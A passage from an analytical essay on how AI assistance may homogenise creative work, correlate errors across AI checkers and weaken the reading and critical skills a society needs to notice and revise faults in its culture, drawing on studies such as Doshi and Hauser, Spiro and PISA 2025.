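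People can find alternatives through independent creative production, but they can also remember them, borrow them from another country or get them from a machine. A description of an alternative may not be enough. A novelist can describe a sugar estate without slaves, but only a trial can show whether people will work there for wages. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats the abolition of slavery as a series of "experiments in living", in which Haiti, Jamaica, the United States and other societies had to find out what free labour would mean in practice.

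Deliberative forums help people agree on what they want instead, but some changes need little agreement. Musical taste can shift through millions of separate choices, and a determined minority can sometimes overturn a convention that the majority has never discussed.

Of the five capacities, the economic leverage of creators fits the argument least well. The abolitionists used economic pressure, but it came from consumers, and ending the slave trade still took an Act of Parliament. The list also leaves out voters, courts, regulators and strikers in other trades, all of whom can make an institution comply.

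Channels that AI does not filter can spread even a change that threatens the systems running the other channels. A filtered feed may also spread such a change if posts about it happen to attract clicks, and a government can spread one through schools. Unfiltered channels also help with every other step, because people use them to hear about faults and find others who object.

Williams divides the process into two stages, recognition and implementation. His example suggests why a finer division is useful. A philosopher might know that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist might know that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer might know how to make fishing nets that spare them. Dolphins will keep dying until someone combines this knowledge and the result reaches fishermen or the legislators who can regulate them. The process can fail at any of these points, and each failure needs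 a different remedy.

### Whether AI could do the revising

If AI systems can produce and spread a culture, perhaps they can also repair it. A system that served people's considered interests could read far more complaints than a newspaper's staff could, compare them with other countries' experience, draft alternatives, and adjust a billion feeds once people had agreed on an alternative. People have already adopted alternatives that AI supplied. Guilbeault and colleagues report that AlphaGo's unconventional move led to more novelty and better play among human Go players.

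An assistant can serve its user faithfully and still get in the way of change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* simulates people who each have a personal AI assistant. The assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values and, through its conversation, pulls the user back towards them. Meanwhile circumstances change, and so do the values that suit them. In the simplest version of the model, users always trail some way behind the change, and having an assistant multiplies that lag by

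1 + α/λ

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is the speed at which it updates its picture of the user. Both are 0.1 by default, so the assistant doubles the lag. If it updated five times as fast, it would lengthen the lag by only a fifth. After a sudden large shock, users whose assistants pull strongly take much longer to recover. They may also keep trusting the assistant throughout, because they judge it by how well it agrees with them. The paper calls this a trust trap.

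The model assumes there is a best set of values to lag behind, which nobody could identify for a real culture. Faster updating removes most of the extra lag in the model, which suggests a remedy. But an assistant that updates quickly only keeps up with its user, so it won't notice a fault that the user has missed.

### Checkers that share the fault

A system built to look for faults might have the same faults. If a chatbot has learned from its training data to treat some practice as normal, people find out very little by asking it whether the practice is normal, and they may not find out much more by asking a second chatbot.

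Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three companies' models that newer ones have since replaced. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters make errors of similar size, and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, then averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging those of

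n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and no number of additional models would bring the total above 1.3. With a correlation of 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1, and a large crowd is worth nearly 5.

People have blind spots of their own, and the models seem to have learned many of them. Spiro compared average errors across five subject areas and found that the models' errors had a correlation of 0.87 with those in human forecasts on questions settled before ChatGPT came out. Five areas is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that human checkers would miss some of the same things as the models. A crowd of people has the advantage that its members differ more from one another than models do. Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to people on the forecasting platform, although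 these were unusually skilled forecasters and the study could easily have missed a small effect.

Several AI systems would make human checking less necessary if they were independent of one another. Using different companies' products doesn't guarantee independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors are more alike if the models come from the same developer, share a base design, or are more accurate. More accurate models may therefore be less useful as checks on each other.

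In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to tell which models are likely to fail independently. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together. Larger savings mean the two models' answers have more patterns in common. They then counted how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten sets of test questions. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the most possible, the pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 on average and the least similar pairs scored 0.086. Pairs whose answers differed more in meaning did not score lower than the rest.

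It may be possible to choose AI checkers that share far fewer mistakes, but somebody would have to test them for this, because chatbots that appear to disagree can still make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou haven't yet tested whether a group of models chosen this way performs better. Their test questions also had correct answers. It would be much harder to find out whether two systems share a blind spot on cultural questions, because most of those have no correct answer.

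### Who decides what counts as a fault

Even with independent checkers, somebody has to decide which reported faults to correct. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) accepts AI detecting errors, translating them for different groups and setting out the options. But it argues that society loses its ability to update its own understanding of the world if AI alone decides which errors matter.

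If a wise machine were in charge of revising a culture, people couldn't revise it themselves, because they would need the machine's cooperation to change any result they disliked. A defender of AI revision could answer that they would still be better off than with their own muddled institutions, and that may be true, but they would have lost the ability to change the culture on their own.

People can use AI to draft alternatives and spread them, provided that it isn't the system they are trying to change. Letting AI find the faults is riskier, because its blind spots do the most damage there. Letting it choose the alternative is also riskier, because people decide what they want by agreeing on one.

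### What flawless AI would leave to people

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, tests a similar idea by assuming that the technology works perfectly. If people need to learn things only because AI makes mistakes, they will need to learn less with every improvement. Yao therefore imagines an AI that carries out any specified task flawlessly, without bias or factual error, but has no authority to decide which goals people should pursue or who must answer for the result. Five capacities still have to stay with people and their institutions:

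- **End-setting** is the ability to say what a system is for, and to change one's mind about it. A perfectly accurate system can raise a school's test scores, but its accuracy doesn't show that test scores are what the school should care about.
- **Reason-giving** means connecting a result to considerations that other people can inspect and challenge.
- **Contestability** requires affected people to have the skill and the standing to challenge a decision, which takes more than a formal right to complain.
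- **Refusal and revision** go together because opting out achieves little unless people can build something else.
- **Participation** means taking part in practices, such as seminars and public hearings, through which people learn to object, justify themselves and answer to others.

Some of this conclusion follows from how Yao sets up the case. If the imagined AI is defined as having no authority over goals, then goals remain a human responsibility, and someone who thinks AI should have that authority has no reason to be persuaded. The thought experiment does make clear that giving AI this authority would be a political decision, which better performance wouldn't settle.

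Yao calls the loss of these abilities capacity dissolution and distinguishes it from deskilling. Deskilling means that someone can no longer do a task without help. In capacity dissolution, the work still gets done, but people can no longer explain, challenge or correct it. Either can happen without the other. Most people can no longer use logarithm tables, but they have no less control over their lives. A benefits office might employ experts who could do every calculation by hand. It might also send out correct decisions and offer a formal appeal, yet give applicants no way to reach anyone who can explain the reasons for the rules.

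The loss is gradual. As in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, people get less practice at judging results as they delegate more, but in Yao's account the results look as good as before or better, so nobody has an obvious reason to stop. The harm appears later, when someone needs to challenge or repair the system and the people who should be able to help are out of practice. This is a plausible account of how AI mediation might erode the abilities that revision needs, but the analysis is conceptual and Yao doesn't measure anything.

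Yao also accepts that AI can strengthen these abilities. The same tutoring program might prompt a student to explain a step before it gives feedback, or it might complete the assignment, depending on how a school uses it.

Yao's list partly overlaps with the five capacities for revising a culture. Giving reasons takes literacy and critical skills. Challenging a decision takes a forum and usually some leverage. People can refuse a system more easily if they can produce something to replace it, and they participate both in forums and in making things together. End-setting has no real counterpart among the five capacities, although forums come closest. This is a weakness in the list of five, because people could keep all of those capacities and use them to pursue goals that a machine had suggested.

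Yao, in turn, includes nothing like unfiltered channels. Most of Yao's examples come from schools, hospitals and public offices, where people usually know that a decision has been made about them and roughly who made it. People are not notified when a feed changes their country's sense of humour.

### How many people need to keep a capacity

Yao thinks that no society can expect everyone to keep every ability, but that leaving them all to a few experts is also a mistake. He compares relying on experts in this way to a democracy whose citizens can no longer understand, criticise or replace their representatives. He wants abilities spread among the people a system affects, as well as intermediaries such as teachers, doctors and lawyers, and communities that have somewhere to argue about standards.

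The number of people needed depends on the step. A few hundred practitioners might keep a craft or a style of music alive, as long as others could learn it from them. Many more people must be able to notice faults, because the people an arrangement harms are often the first to know. Anderson argues that a society is more likely to correct systematic moral biases if everyone affected can help to design and interpret its experiments, and a panel of professional critics can't do that for them. Making an institution comply usually takes another institution, such as a parliament, a court or a union.

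Spreading a change may take a sizeable minority. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) had groups interact until they settled on a shared convention, then had confederates push for a different one. Their model predicted that a group would switch once confederates made up about 25 per cent of it. They ran five trials below that level and five above it, and minorities that reached the critical size consistently overturned the convention. In Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, Damon Centola says that a minority of 24 per cent has little visible effect, so campaigners may give up when they are very close to succeeding.

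The one-quarter threshold is not a general rule. Centola and colleagues expect it to vary with the setting, and they tested artificial conventions that nobody had grown up with or made money from. They explain in their supplementary materials that participants couldn't tell confederates from other participants, and people online often can't tell software from a person. The committed minority could therefore consist largely of AI accounts, and where a quarter of a group is enough to revise its conventions, anyone able to fake that quarter could revise them.

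### A test for what belongs on the list

Yao defends his list by arguing that omitting any one item can leave a point at which people give up responsibility instead of delegating work. A stricter test for the capacities that revision needs is whether people who lost one of them but kept the rest could still change the culture soon enough to be useful and without unbearable sacrifice. If they could, that capacity may be helpful but it isn't necessary.

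Memory of alternatives mostly fails this test. People who had forgotten that things were ever different could still invent something new, provided they were able to create independently. The exceptions are practices that are too intricate to reinvent in time, such as a language. Living practitioners are usually the ones who remember those, so this kind of memory fits under creative production. (Archives and AI systems may also store lost skills, though people would still have to relearn them.)

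Revision would certainly fail if people had no free time, because nobody could read critically, go to a meeting or write a song. But free time is a condition for having any of the five capacities, so it doesn't need a separate place on the list. Williams makes a similar point about wealth, arguing that a society struggling to survive can't afford to change its institutions even if it knows it should. AI could help with both if it gives people more free time and makes the economy richer.

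Legal rights are harder to classify. Few people in Britain could vote in 1807, and women, who could not, took a large part in the sugar boycott, so a movement can succeed without some rights that now seem basic. But the abolition movement did need a parliament that could pass and enforce a law. Without any legal or political power, creators might have leverage over AI companies and still be unable to change a school curriculum. The power to make and enforce law therefore passes the test, but it is missing from the list of five.

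By the same test, creators' leverage isn't always necessary. If the other four capacities were intact and a parliament could order a company to change its feed, people could revise the feed even if musicians and journalists had nothing to bargain with. Creators' leverage matters more when legislators can't or won't act, and in matters the law should leave alone. A free country won't pass a law against bland songs, so if people get tired of them, much of the pressure for something better will have to come from songwriters and listeners.

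## Independent creative production

A society has independent creative production if people can make works that AI neither generated nor steered, and if enough of them do so to supply real alternatives. Listeners who tire of bland songs, for example, need other songs to turn to. The works can also be novels, sermons, jokes, recipes or arguments for a law. AI steers a work if it makes or narrows the choices that set the work apart from others. Having once read a chatbot's poem doesn't count as steering, because most writers probably have by now, and writers have always absorbed things they didn't seek out.

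If a novelist gets her plots from a chatbot and writes every sentence herself, her book may be excellent, but AI has still steered it, because the plot determines much of what a novel is about. She may still be able to devise a plot on her own, but the book doesn't show whether she can. If most novelists worked this way, readers who disliked the plots would find few others in the shops, and nobody would know how many of the writers could still supply them.

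A song that a musician writes, plays and records counts as independent work even if AI then masters it (makes the final adjustments to loudness and tone before release). Without the AI, the song would still exist and would just sound a bit rougher. It might not count if people objected to how music sounds and everyone's mastering software pushed recordings towards that sound.

The number of works people publish is a poor measure of independent creative production, because they could publish more novels than ever and take all the plots from chatbots. Quality ratings don't measure it either, because a rough alternative that people can improve later is still useful to someone who wants to change course. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled the results of many studies and found that AI and people did about equally well on creative tasks on average, with moderate advantages mainly for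 GPT-4. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), groups of people who took turns writing and revising stories earned lower ratings than groups of AI systems doing the same, but the people's stories differed from one another far more.

Work made with AI can also be original, but its supply depends on a system that people may want to change. AI systems also tend towards the generic without human input. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes an experiment by Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau in which AI systems repeatedly described images and regenerated them from the descriptions. The systems ended up producing a set of bland stock pictures, although nobody had retrained them. Few people use AI this way, as the article notes, but the experiment gives some idea of what to expect if people stopped contributing anything of their own.

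AI could erode people's capacity for independent creative production by crowding them out. Cheap AI works would displace human ones, and without an audience or income, people would stop making things or never start. Alternatively, people might keep making things while their ideas grew more alike, or while they lost the ability to come up with ideas unaided. A quota or a label might help with crowding out, but it would do little for a writer who can no longer come up with ideas unaided.

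### What AI publishes and what people see

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues give the best estimate of how much of the web is written by AI. They sampled 5.1 million pages, dating from January 2019 to August 2026, from the archives of Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies the public web. AI detectors miss some AI writing and flag some human writing, so the researchers used two detectors, estimated their error rates from texts of known origin and from pages older than ChatGPT, and corrected the totals. By August 2026, about 24 per cent of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

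The share of pages containing AI text varied widely. It was 33 per cent for pages in English only and 17 per cent for pages with no English. It was 29.5 per cent for .com pages and about 6 per cent for pages on American government and university domains. Visokay and colleagues also sorted websites by PageRank, which gives a site a high score if many other high-scoring sites link to it. The highest-scoring group consists of a few hundred sites, such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's, and 11.6 per cent of its pages contained AI text. In the lowest-scoring group, which includes small firms, local clubs and personal sites, 27.5 per cent of pages did.

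PageRank also gives a crude estimate of attention, because it can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on a site. Over the whole period, the most central group held about 4 per cent of the pages, but that person would have spent 30 per cent of their time there. Weighting pages by this measure would lower the 24 per cent to between 16 and 21 per cent. Real readers don't click at random, and links are only loosely related to visits, but AI text is probably less common among the pages people read than among all pages.

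The web figures are also weaker evidence of crowding out than they seem. If people have published 100 pages and AI adds 32, AI's share is 24 per cent, even though no human pages have disappeared. The detectors don't measure independence either. They might flag a nurse's own account of her work because she used AI to tidy up the English, and they probably wouldn't flag the novelist with the borrowed plot.

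The gap between output and attention is even wider in music. The streaming service Deezer, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks made up only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 per cent of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent. If the fraudulent share were still that high, genuine listening to AI tracks would be less than half a per cent of all streams.

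The two shares differ because making another AI track costs almost nothing, while listeners have no more time than before. An uploader can publish thousands of tracks and profit if a few become popular. Listeners replay songs they know, follow musicians they have heard of and take suggestions from friends or from the service. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so their small share of streams reflects people's taste as well as a company decision that Deezer could reverse.

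Existing audiences protect established musicians, but not a nineteen-year-old with no followers whose first song is uploaded on the same day as 90,000 AI tracks. New styles often come from people in that position. Crowding out could therefore do much of its damage while AI's share of listening is still tiny. The Deezer figures and the web estimates would not show this damage, because they don't measure how many individual makers give up.

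### Stories that resemble one another

Most of the debate about convergence goes back to an experiment in Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some writers could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence plot idea, some for up to five, and the rest worked without AI. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help. Writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher on novelty than those without AI, and 9 per cent higher on usefulness (roughly, how publishable the story was). The gains went mainly to writers who had done badly on a short creativity test beforehand, while those who had done best gained very little.

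Doshi and Hauser then converted each story into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close it was to the average story in its group on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised the similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Each rise is about a tenth of the range of scores among the unaided stories, which spanned only 8.1 points. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by accepting help but together they produce a narrower set of stories.

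The experiment is now fairly old, and the writers who took part could only request ideas from the model, not discuss them with it, but later findings are mostly consistent with it. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, an article by Doshi, Hauser and others in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports the same pattern across several studies, including caption contests and collaborative storytelling. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but reliable homogenisation effect, meaning that works became more alike across a group.

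*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, reports an effect of d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. This means that if one work made with AI and one made without it were picked at random, the AI-assisted work would be the more typical of its group about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI had no effect. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker when they could suggest almost anything.

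Chatbots from different companies produce similar ideas, which helps explain the convergence. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. A typical chatbot did at least as well as the average person on most of the tests, but the chatbots' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did. When the researchers changed the settings to make the output more random, they got nonsense. Writers may therefore find few fresh ideas by switching to another company's chatbot.

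Something similar may already be happening outside the laboratory. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The later essays used more varied words to express less varied ideas. Comparing years can't fully separate the effect of AI from other changes, such as new essay topics, but the sample is large and the applicants had good reason to try to stand out. The finding also suggests that convergence is easy to miss, because an admissions officer judging by the wording might think the essays were becoming more original.

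### What people can do after the AI is gone

Convergence would be easy to undo if people's ideas diverged again as soon as they stopped using a chatbot. A few experiments have taken the AI away to test whether this happens.

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) brought 61 students into a laboratory on seven consecutive days. Each day the students listed unusual uses for an everyday object and then proposed a new feature for a product. From day 2 to day 6, 31 students had ChatGPT and 30 worked alone. Nobody had it on days 1 and 7, and 30 days after the experiment all the students did one more uses task without help. The students produced 3,302 ideas and 427 product proposals.

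The ChatGPT group earned better ratings while it had ChatGPT and lost nearly all of that advantage on day 7. This drop doesn't show that the students lost any ability, because on most measures they ended up about as creative as those who hadn't used ChatGPT. The paper is inconsistent about day 30, where the text reports no difference in novelty but one table lists a significant difference in favour of the former ChatGPT users. Either way, the paper gives no evidence that five days of ChatGPT made students less creative.

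The title also says that "homogeneity persists", but the evidence for this is weaker than that suggests. On a scale where 1 means identical, the ChatGPT group's ideas had an average similarity of 0.53 on day 6, against 0.38 for the others. The figures were 0.36 and 0.33 on day 7, and 0.39 and 0.33 on day 30. A separate measure of the ideas' spread showed no difference between the groups on day 7, but a narrower spread in the ChatGPT group on day 30. Some effect may have lingered, but with about thirty people in each group, a few unusual students could shift the averages, and it is odd for a leftover effect to grow after a month without ChatGPT.

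In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2025) tested many more people for a much shorter time. In their first experiment, 460 participants did three rounds of the uses task. One group saw ideas from GPT-4o, another saw GPT-4o's strategies for finding ideas, and a third got no help. After a minute playing the video game Snake, everyone did another round without help.

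In that round, people who had seen the AI's ideas did about as well as people who had seen nothing. Those who had seen its strategies were less original than the group that saw nothing, and their ideas were more alike. The second experiment gave 640 people puzzles in which they had to find a word that goes with three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". People who had received hints from the AI later solved 10.6 percentage points fewer puzzles on their own than people who had never had help.

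This is surprising, because learning a method ought to help people once they are on their own. Perhaps people kept trying to apply the strategies to objects they didn't suit. We can't tell from the experiment whether AI was to blame, since the strategies came from a standard brainstorming technique and no group got the same list from a human teacher. The session lasted about twelve minutes, so the results show what happens after a few suggestions and provide very little evidence about years of use.

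The two studies also do not confirm each other. Liu and colleagues found lingering similarity after people had used ChatGPT to do the tasks, whereas Kumar and colleagues found it after people had been given strategies but not after they had been given ready-made ideas. De Rooij and Biskjaer pooled the studies that tested people again afterwards and found that some similarity carried over, but Dolan notes that this part of their analysis relies on few studies. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested a different kind of task and found that people who had lost AI help did worse on a reading exercise than people who had never had it.

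### The erosion hypothesis

Gupta and Shabista (2026), in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, propose that people who habitually use AI for creative work gradually lose the ability to come up with ideas, to move between different kinds of idea and to trust their own creativity. They present no data, but they suggest how this might happen. People who are always given ideas get less practice at having them and at tolerating the uncomfortable early stage when nothing has taken shape. They may also credit the AI with their successes and lose confidence. People learn to judge ideas partly by producing bad ones, so someone who rarely produces ideas may become a worse judge of what the AI offers.

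Of these abilities, judging ideas would matter most for changing a culture, because people who judge ideas poorly would be worse at both noticing faults and choosing alternatives. It is also the hardest to test with the usual creativity task, which asks people to list uses for a brick.

The case for the hypothesis rests on analogies. Gupta and Shabista cite a study in which people who relied more on satellite navigation over three years had steeper declines in spatial memory. They also cite a 1986 review that found no significant harm to students' computational skills when teachers used pocket calculators thoughtfully, so one analogy supports the hypothesis and the other counts against it. They also cite a 2011 analysis showing that American students' scores on a creativity test had fallen since 1990, but it was published long before generative AI.

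The hypothesis makes a testable prediction that over two years, heavy users will decline more than light users on creativity tests taken without AI, even after adjusting for their starting scores. Gupta and Shabista want researchers to recruit people before they start using AI and follow them for two to four years. Such people are getting harder to find because over a billion people already use AI assistants. They are especially scarce among the young, who worry Gupta and Shabista most because they might never acquire the ability to create without AI.

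### Where AI made ideas more varied

Some experiments had the opposite result. For *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) recruited 844 volunteers, many through a newsletter for creative professionals. Each volunteer saw six example uses for an object, ranked them and added one of their own. The human examples came from previous participants in the same chain, so ideas passed from person to person for up to twenty steps. Some chains contained only human ideas, while others included a few or many from ChatGPT.

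Seeing many AI ideas did not detectably change the creativity of people's own ideas, but it made those ideas more varied across the group. In the human-only chains, ideas became more alike as people built on what they had just read. AI suggestions seem to have interrupted this by introducing outside ideas. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* also found that people can converge without AI. Its human stories became less diverse as others revised them, though they had started out much more varied than the AI stories.

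The volunteers in this experiment saw AI ideas mixed in with human ones and did not ask for them. The experiment also used ChatGPT-3.5, which is long out of date. Still, the result suggests that AI can widen the range of a small group's ideas when it is one source among several, and that the greater danger is everyone turning to it for a starting point.

Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, tested whether writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment converged because they had all received similar plots. They repeated one of the original prompts 30 times and got plots with an average similarity of 91 out of 100. They then had a model invent ten personas, such as Carlos, a comedy-loving technophile from the Caribbean, and had GPT-4o write 30 plots as each one. Plots by different personas had an average similarity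 of 83.

When people wrote stories with access to these plots, the convergence disappeared. Their stories were 0.49 points less similar than unaided stories with one idea and 0.36 points less similar with up to five, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only 97 stories, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. But its margins of error rule out increases as large as those Doshi and Hauser found, so the small sample probably doesn't fully explain the result. Another analysis suggested that stories written with one AI idea were more varied than unaided ones, but a more cautious version didn't support this.

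Convergence therefore seems to depend a good deal on how companies set up their systems, and they could presumably make the output more varied. That would be good for diversity, but it wouldn't make people more independent. A company that can supply ten personas can also cut them to one, and the novelist who got her plot from a chatbot would be no better at devising her own.

The longest-running evidence comes from Go, where Guilbeault and colleagues report that human play became more novel after AlphaGo. *AI isn't coming for your job, it's coming for your mind* (2026), an article from the investment firm Baillie Gifford, reports the researcher Michael Muthukrishna's explanation that players studied the program's strategies and worked them into their own games. Those games count as independent production, even though some of the ideas came from a machine, because the players now understand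 the moves and could still use them if the program were switched off.

Go has two advantages that most of culture lacks. Players find out whether a new move works, because they win or lose. They also have to compete without the program, so a borrowed opening is of little use unless they understand what should follow it. Novelists have no such clear test of whether a new idea works, and no rule stops them from asking a program to write the next chapter.

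### Attempts to keep independent making alive

Labelling is one of the simplest measures, and Deezer already labels AI tracks. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested labelling by marking the AI ideas in some of their chains. Overall, the labels made no difference to the creativity or diversity of what people wrote. They made people who considered themselves uncreative less likely to follow the AI's ideas, but not people who considered themselves creative. The labels may have encouraged copying on harder objects, but the experiment used only five objects, so this is little more than a guess.

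Labels also require somebody to know how a work was made. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged almost all of it as AI-generated. The writer denied using AI, and the case was still unresolved when Visokay and colleagues wrote about it. Asking writers can also be unreliable. Wan and Kalman had to drop 3 of the 35 writers in their unaided group who admitted using AI, and others may have used it without saying so.

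Quotas for human-made work would also be hard to enforce. France and Canada have long required radio stations to play a minimum share of French-language or Canadian songs, and a similar quota for human-made work could guarantee an audience to newcomers who would otherwise go unnoticed. But while a song's language is easy to identify, it is very hard to prove that AI wrote none of it. A quota that excluded any use of AI would therefore reward people for hiding it. A looser quota that excluded only fully generated works would be easier to enforce and would still give human-made work some protection from being crowded out.

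Paying people to make their work distinctive is another possibility. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports two trials in which writers had different incentives to make their stories distinctive. Most of the people using AI started from very similar drafts, many of which opened with the narrator waking up somewhere. Their stories grew steadily more varied as they worked on them. Groups with different incentives began to diverge about twelve minutes in, when many writers had moved from requesting drafts to editing them, so the incentives seem to have changed what people did with the AI's text more than what they asked it for. Such incentives help with diversity, but the stories still began with an AI draft.

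Regular practice without AI looks more promising for independence itself. Gupta and Shabista suggest that AI tools could include "training modes" that make users do more of the work. But in Kumar and colleagues' results, people whom the AI had coached did worse on their own afterwards than people who had never had its help, so it may be safer to turn the AI off altogether for part of the time, as Go tournaments do. A writing course could let students consult a chatbot between drafts but have them plan and write in a room without one. If Liu and colleagues are right about the lingering similarity, though, the chatbot would still have some influence on what the students wrote there.

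## Literacy and critical skills

Independent songs, novels and arguments are of little use to people who can't judge them. To judge them, people need literacy and critical skills, which here means the ability to read long and difficult texts, weigh evidence, and assess a claim without relying on the system that supplied it.

Suppose a public inquiry publishes a 300-page report on how a video app affects teenagers, and a mother reads a chatbot's one-page summary of it. If she doubts the summary, she can read the chapter it draws on, see how many teenagers the researchers followed, or look for a critic who has read the whole report. If she can only ask the chatbot whether its summary was fair, she lacks the capacity to check it, however good the summary is. Asking another company's chatbot would help only a little, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Nobody can read every report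 in full, but she and enough other people need to be able to read one when something looks wrong, so that somebody will.

Time spent in school is a poor guide to whether people have these skills. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tests 15-year-old students in reading, mathematics and science every few years through its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). In 2025, one in five of these students across the OECD was a low performer in all three subjects, up from 16 per cent in 2022 (OECD, 2026).

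Knowledge of a subject is separate from both literacy and critical skills. Average science scores in OECD countries stayed about the same between 2022 and 2025 while reading scores fell, so students can keep up in a subject while getting worse at following a long text. Someone who knows a lot of history can still believe a well-written but false account of an event they have never heard of.

"AI literacy" usually means knowing what AI tools are good for, how to instruct them and where they go wrong. This overlaps with judging claims, but a person could be very good at getting answers from a chatbot and helpless without one. PISA's new test of problem-solving with digital tools shows such a gap. Almost two-thirds of students reached the relevant level, but only half did so and also showed basic proficiency in science, reading and mathematics.

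People can say they check sources without weighing what those sources contain. In the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46 per cent of students said they check the credibility of sources and trust scientific evidence over common sense. Another 37 per cent said they check sources but still rely on common sense.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Deskilling is losing an ability through disuse, and never-skilling is not acquiring it at all because a machine does the task from the start. An editor who lets software check her facts for five years may lose the ability to check them herself, and a trainee who has only ever seen the software do it may never learn.

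The editor remembers what a careful check involves and may regain the skill with practice. The trainee has nothing to compare the software's work with and can't teach the next trainee. Never-skilling therefore matters more across generations than losing a skill does. The loss ends with the adults who lost the skill if the young still learn it, but if they don't, the number of people who have it keeps falling as older people die.

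The ability to follow and criticise a long argument would decline slowly at first. Suppose 80 per cent of adults have it, but only 40 per cent of the young people now reaching adulthood do. If these young people replace one adult in fifty each year, the overall share falls by 0.8 percentage points annually. After five years it is still 76 per cent, and few people would notice the change. After 25 years it is 60 per cent, and many teachers belong to the less skilled generation, so fewer than 40 per cent of the next generation may learn the skill.

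There is some evidence that using AI can weaken professionals' existing skills and reduce how much they learn of new ones. In a 2025 study of Polish endoscopists, Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in about 28 per cent of them before their clinics introduced AI and about 22 per cent afterwards. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, and those with AI help scored about 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for those without. Neither study settles much. The endoscopists' patients or workload may have changed at the same time as their tools, for instance. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* cites both studies and describes the earlier evidence as mostly correlational or limited to small samples.

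### Reading scores before and after chatbots

PISA 2025 tested 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. Average reading scores across OECD countries fell from 489 in 2015 to 461 in 2025. Fifteen-year-olds typically gain about 20 points a year, so the fall amounts to nearly a year and a half of learning. However, the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* warns against converting points into years mechanically, because the yearly gain varies a lot between countries.

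The test begins with simple written statements that measure how quickly and accurately students read. NDTV reports that the share of "hasty readers", who answer these quickly but incorrectly, rose from 6.6 per cent in 2018 to 11.4 per cent in 2025. Students also left fewer questions unanswered over the same period, so they seem to have become more willing to guess.

The OECD found that between 2018 and 2022 students' reading performance fell most on tasks with longer texts. Students also got markedly worse at evaluating what they had read and at combining information from several places, and declined least at finding a single fact. People who want to change an established practice need the skills that declined most, because the case against it is usually long, disputed and based on several kinds of evidence.

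Reading scores have fallen most among weak readers. The OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025* reports that between 2015 and 2025 scores fell by 38 points at the 25th percentile and by 27 at the 75th. If the people an arrangement harms are often the first to notice its faults, a country can't make up for weak readers' losses with a few excellent critics.

Teenagers' reading scores have probably fallen for reasons beyond boredom with a long test that has no effect on their grades, though boredom may account for some of the decline. Students did report making less effort in 2025 than in earlier years. But the OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* looked for signs of growing fatigue and mostly didn't find them. In most countries, the fall since 2018 was even larger among students who took the reading test first, while they were fresh. Students were also somewhat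 less likely than before to tick the same answer all the way down a questionnaire.

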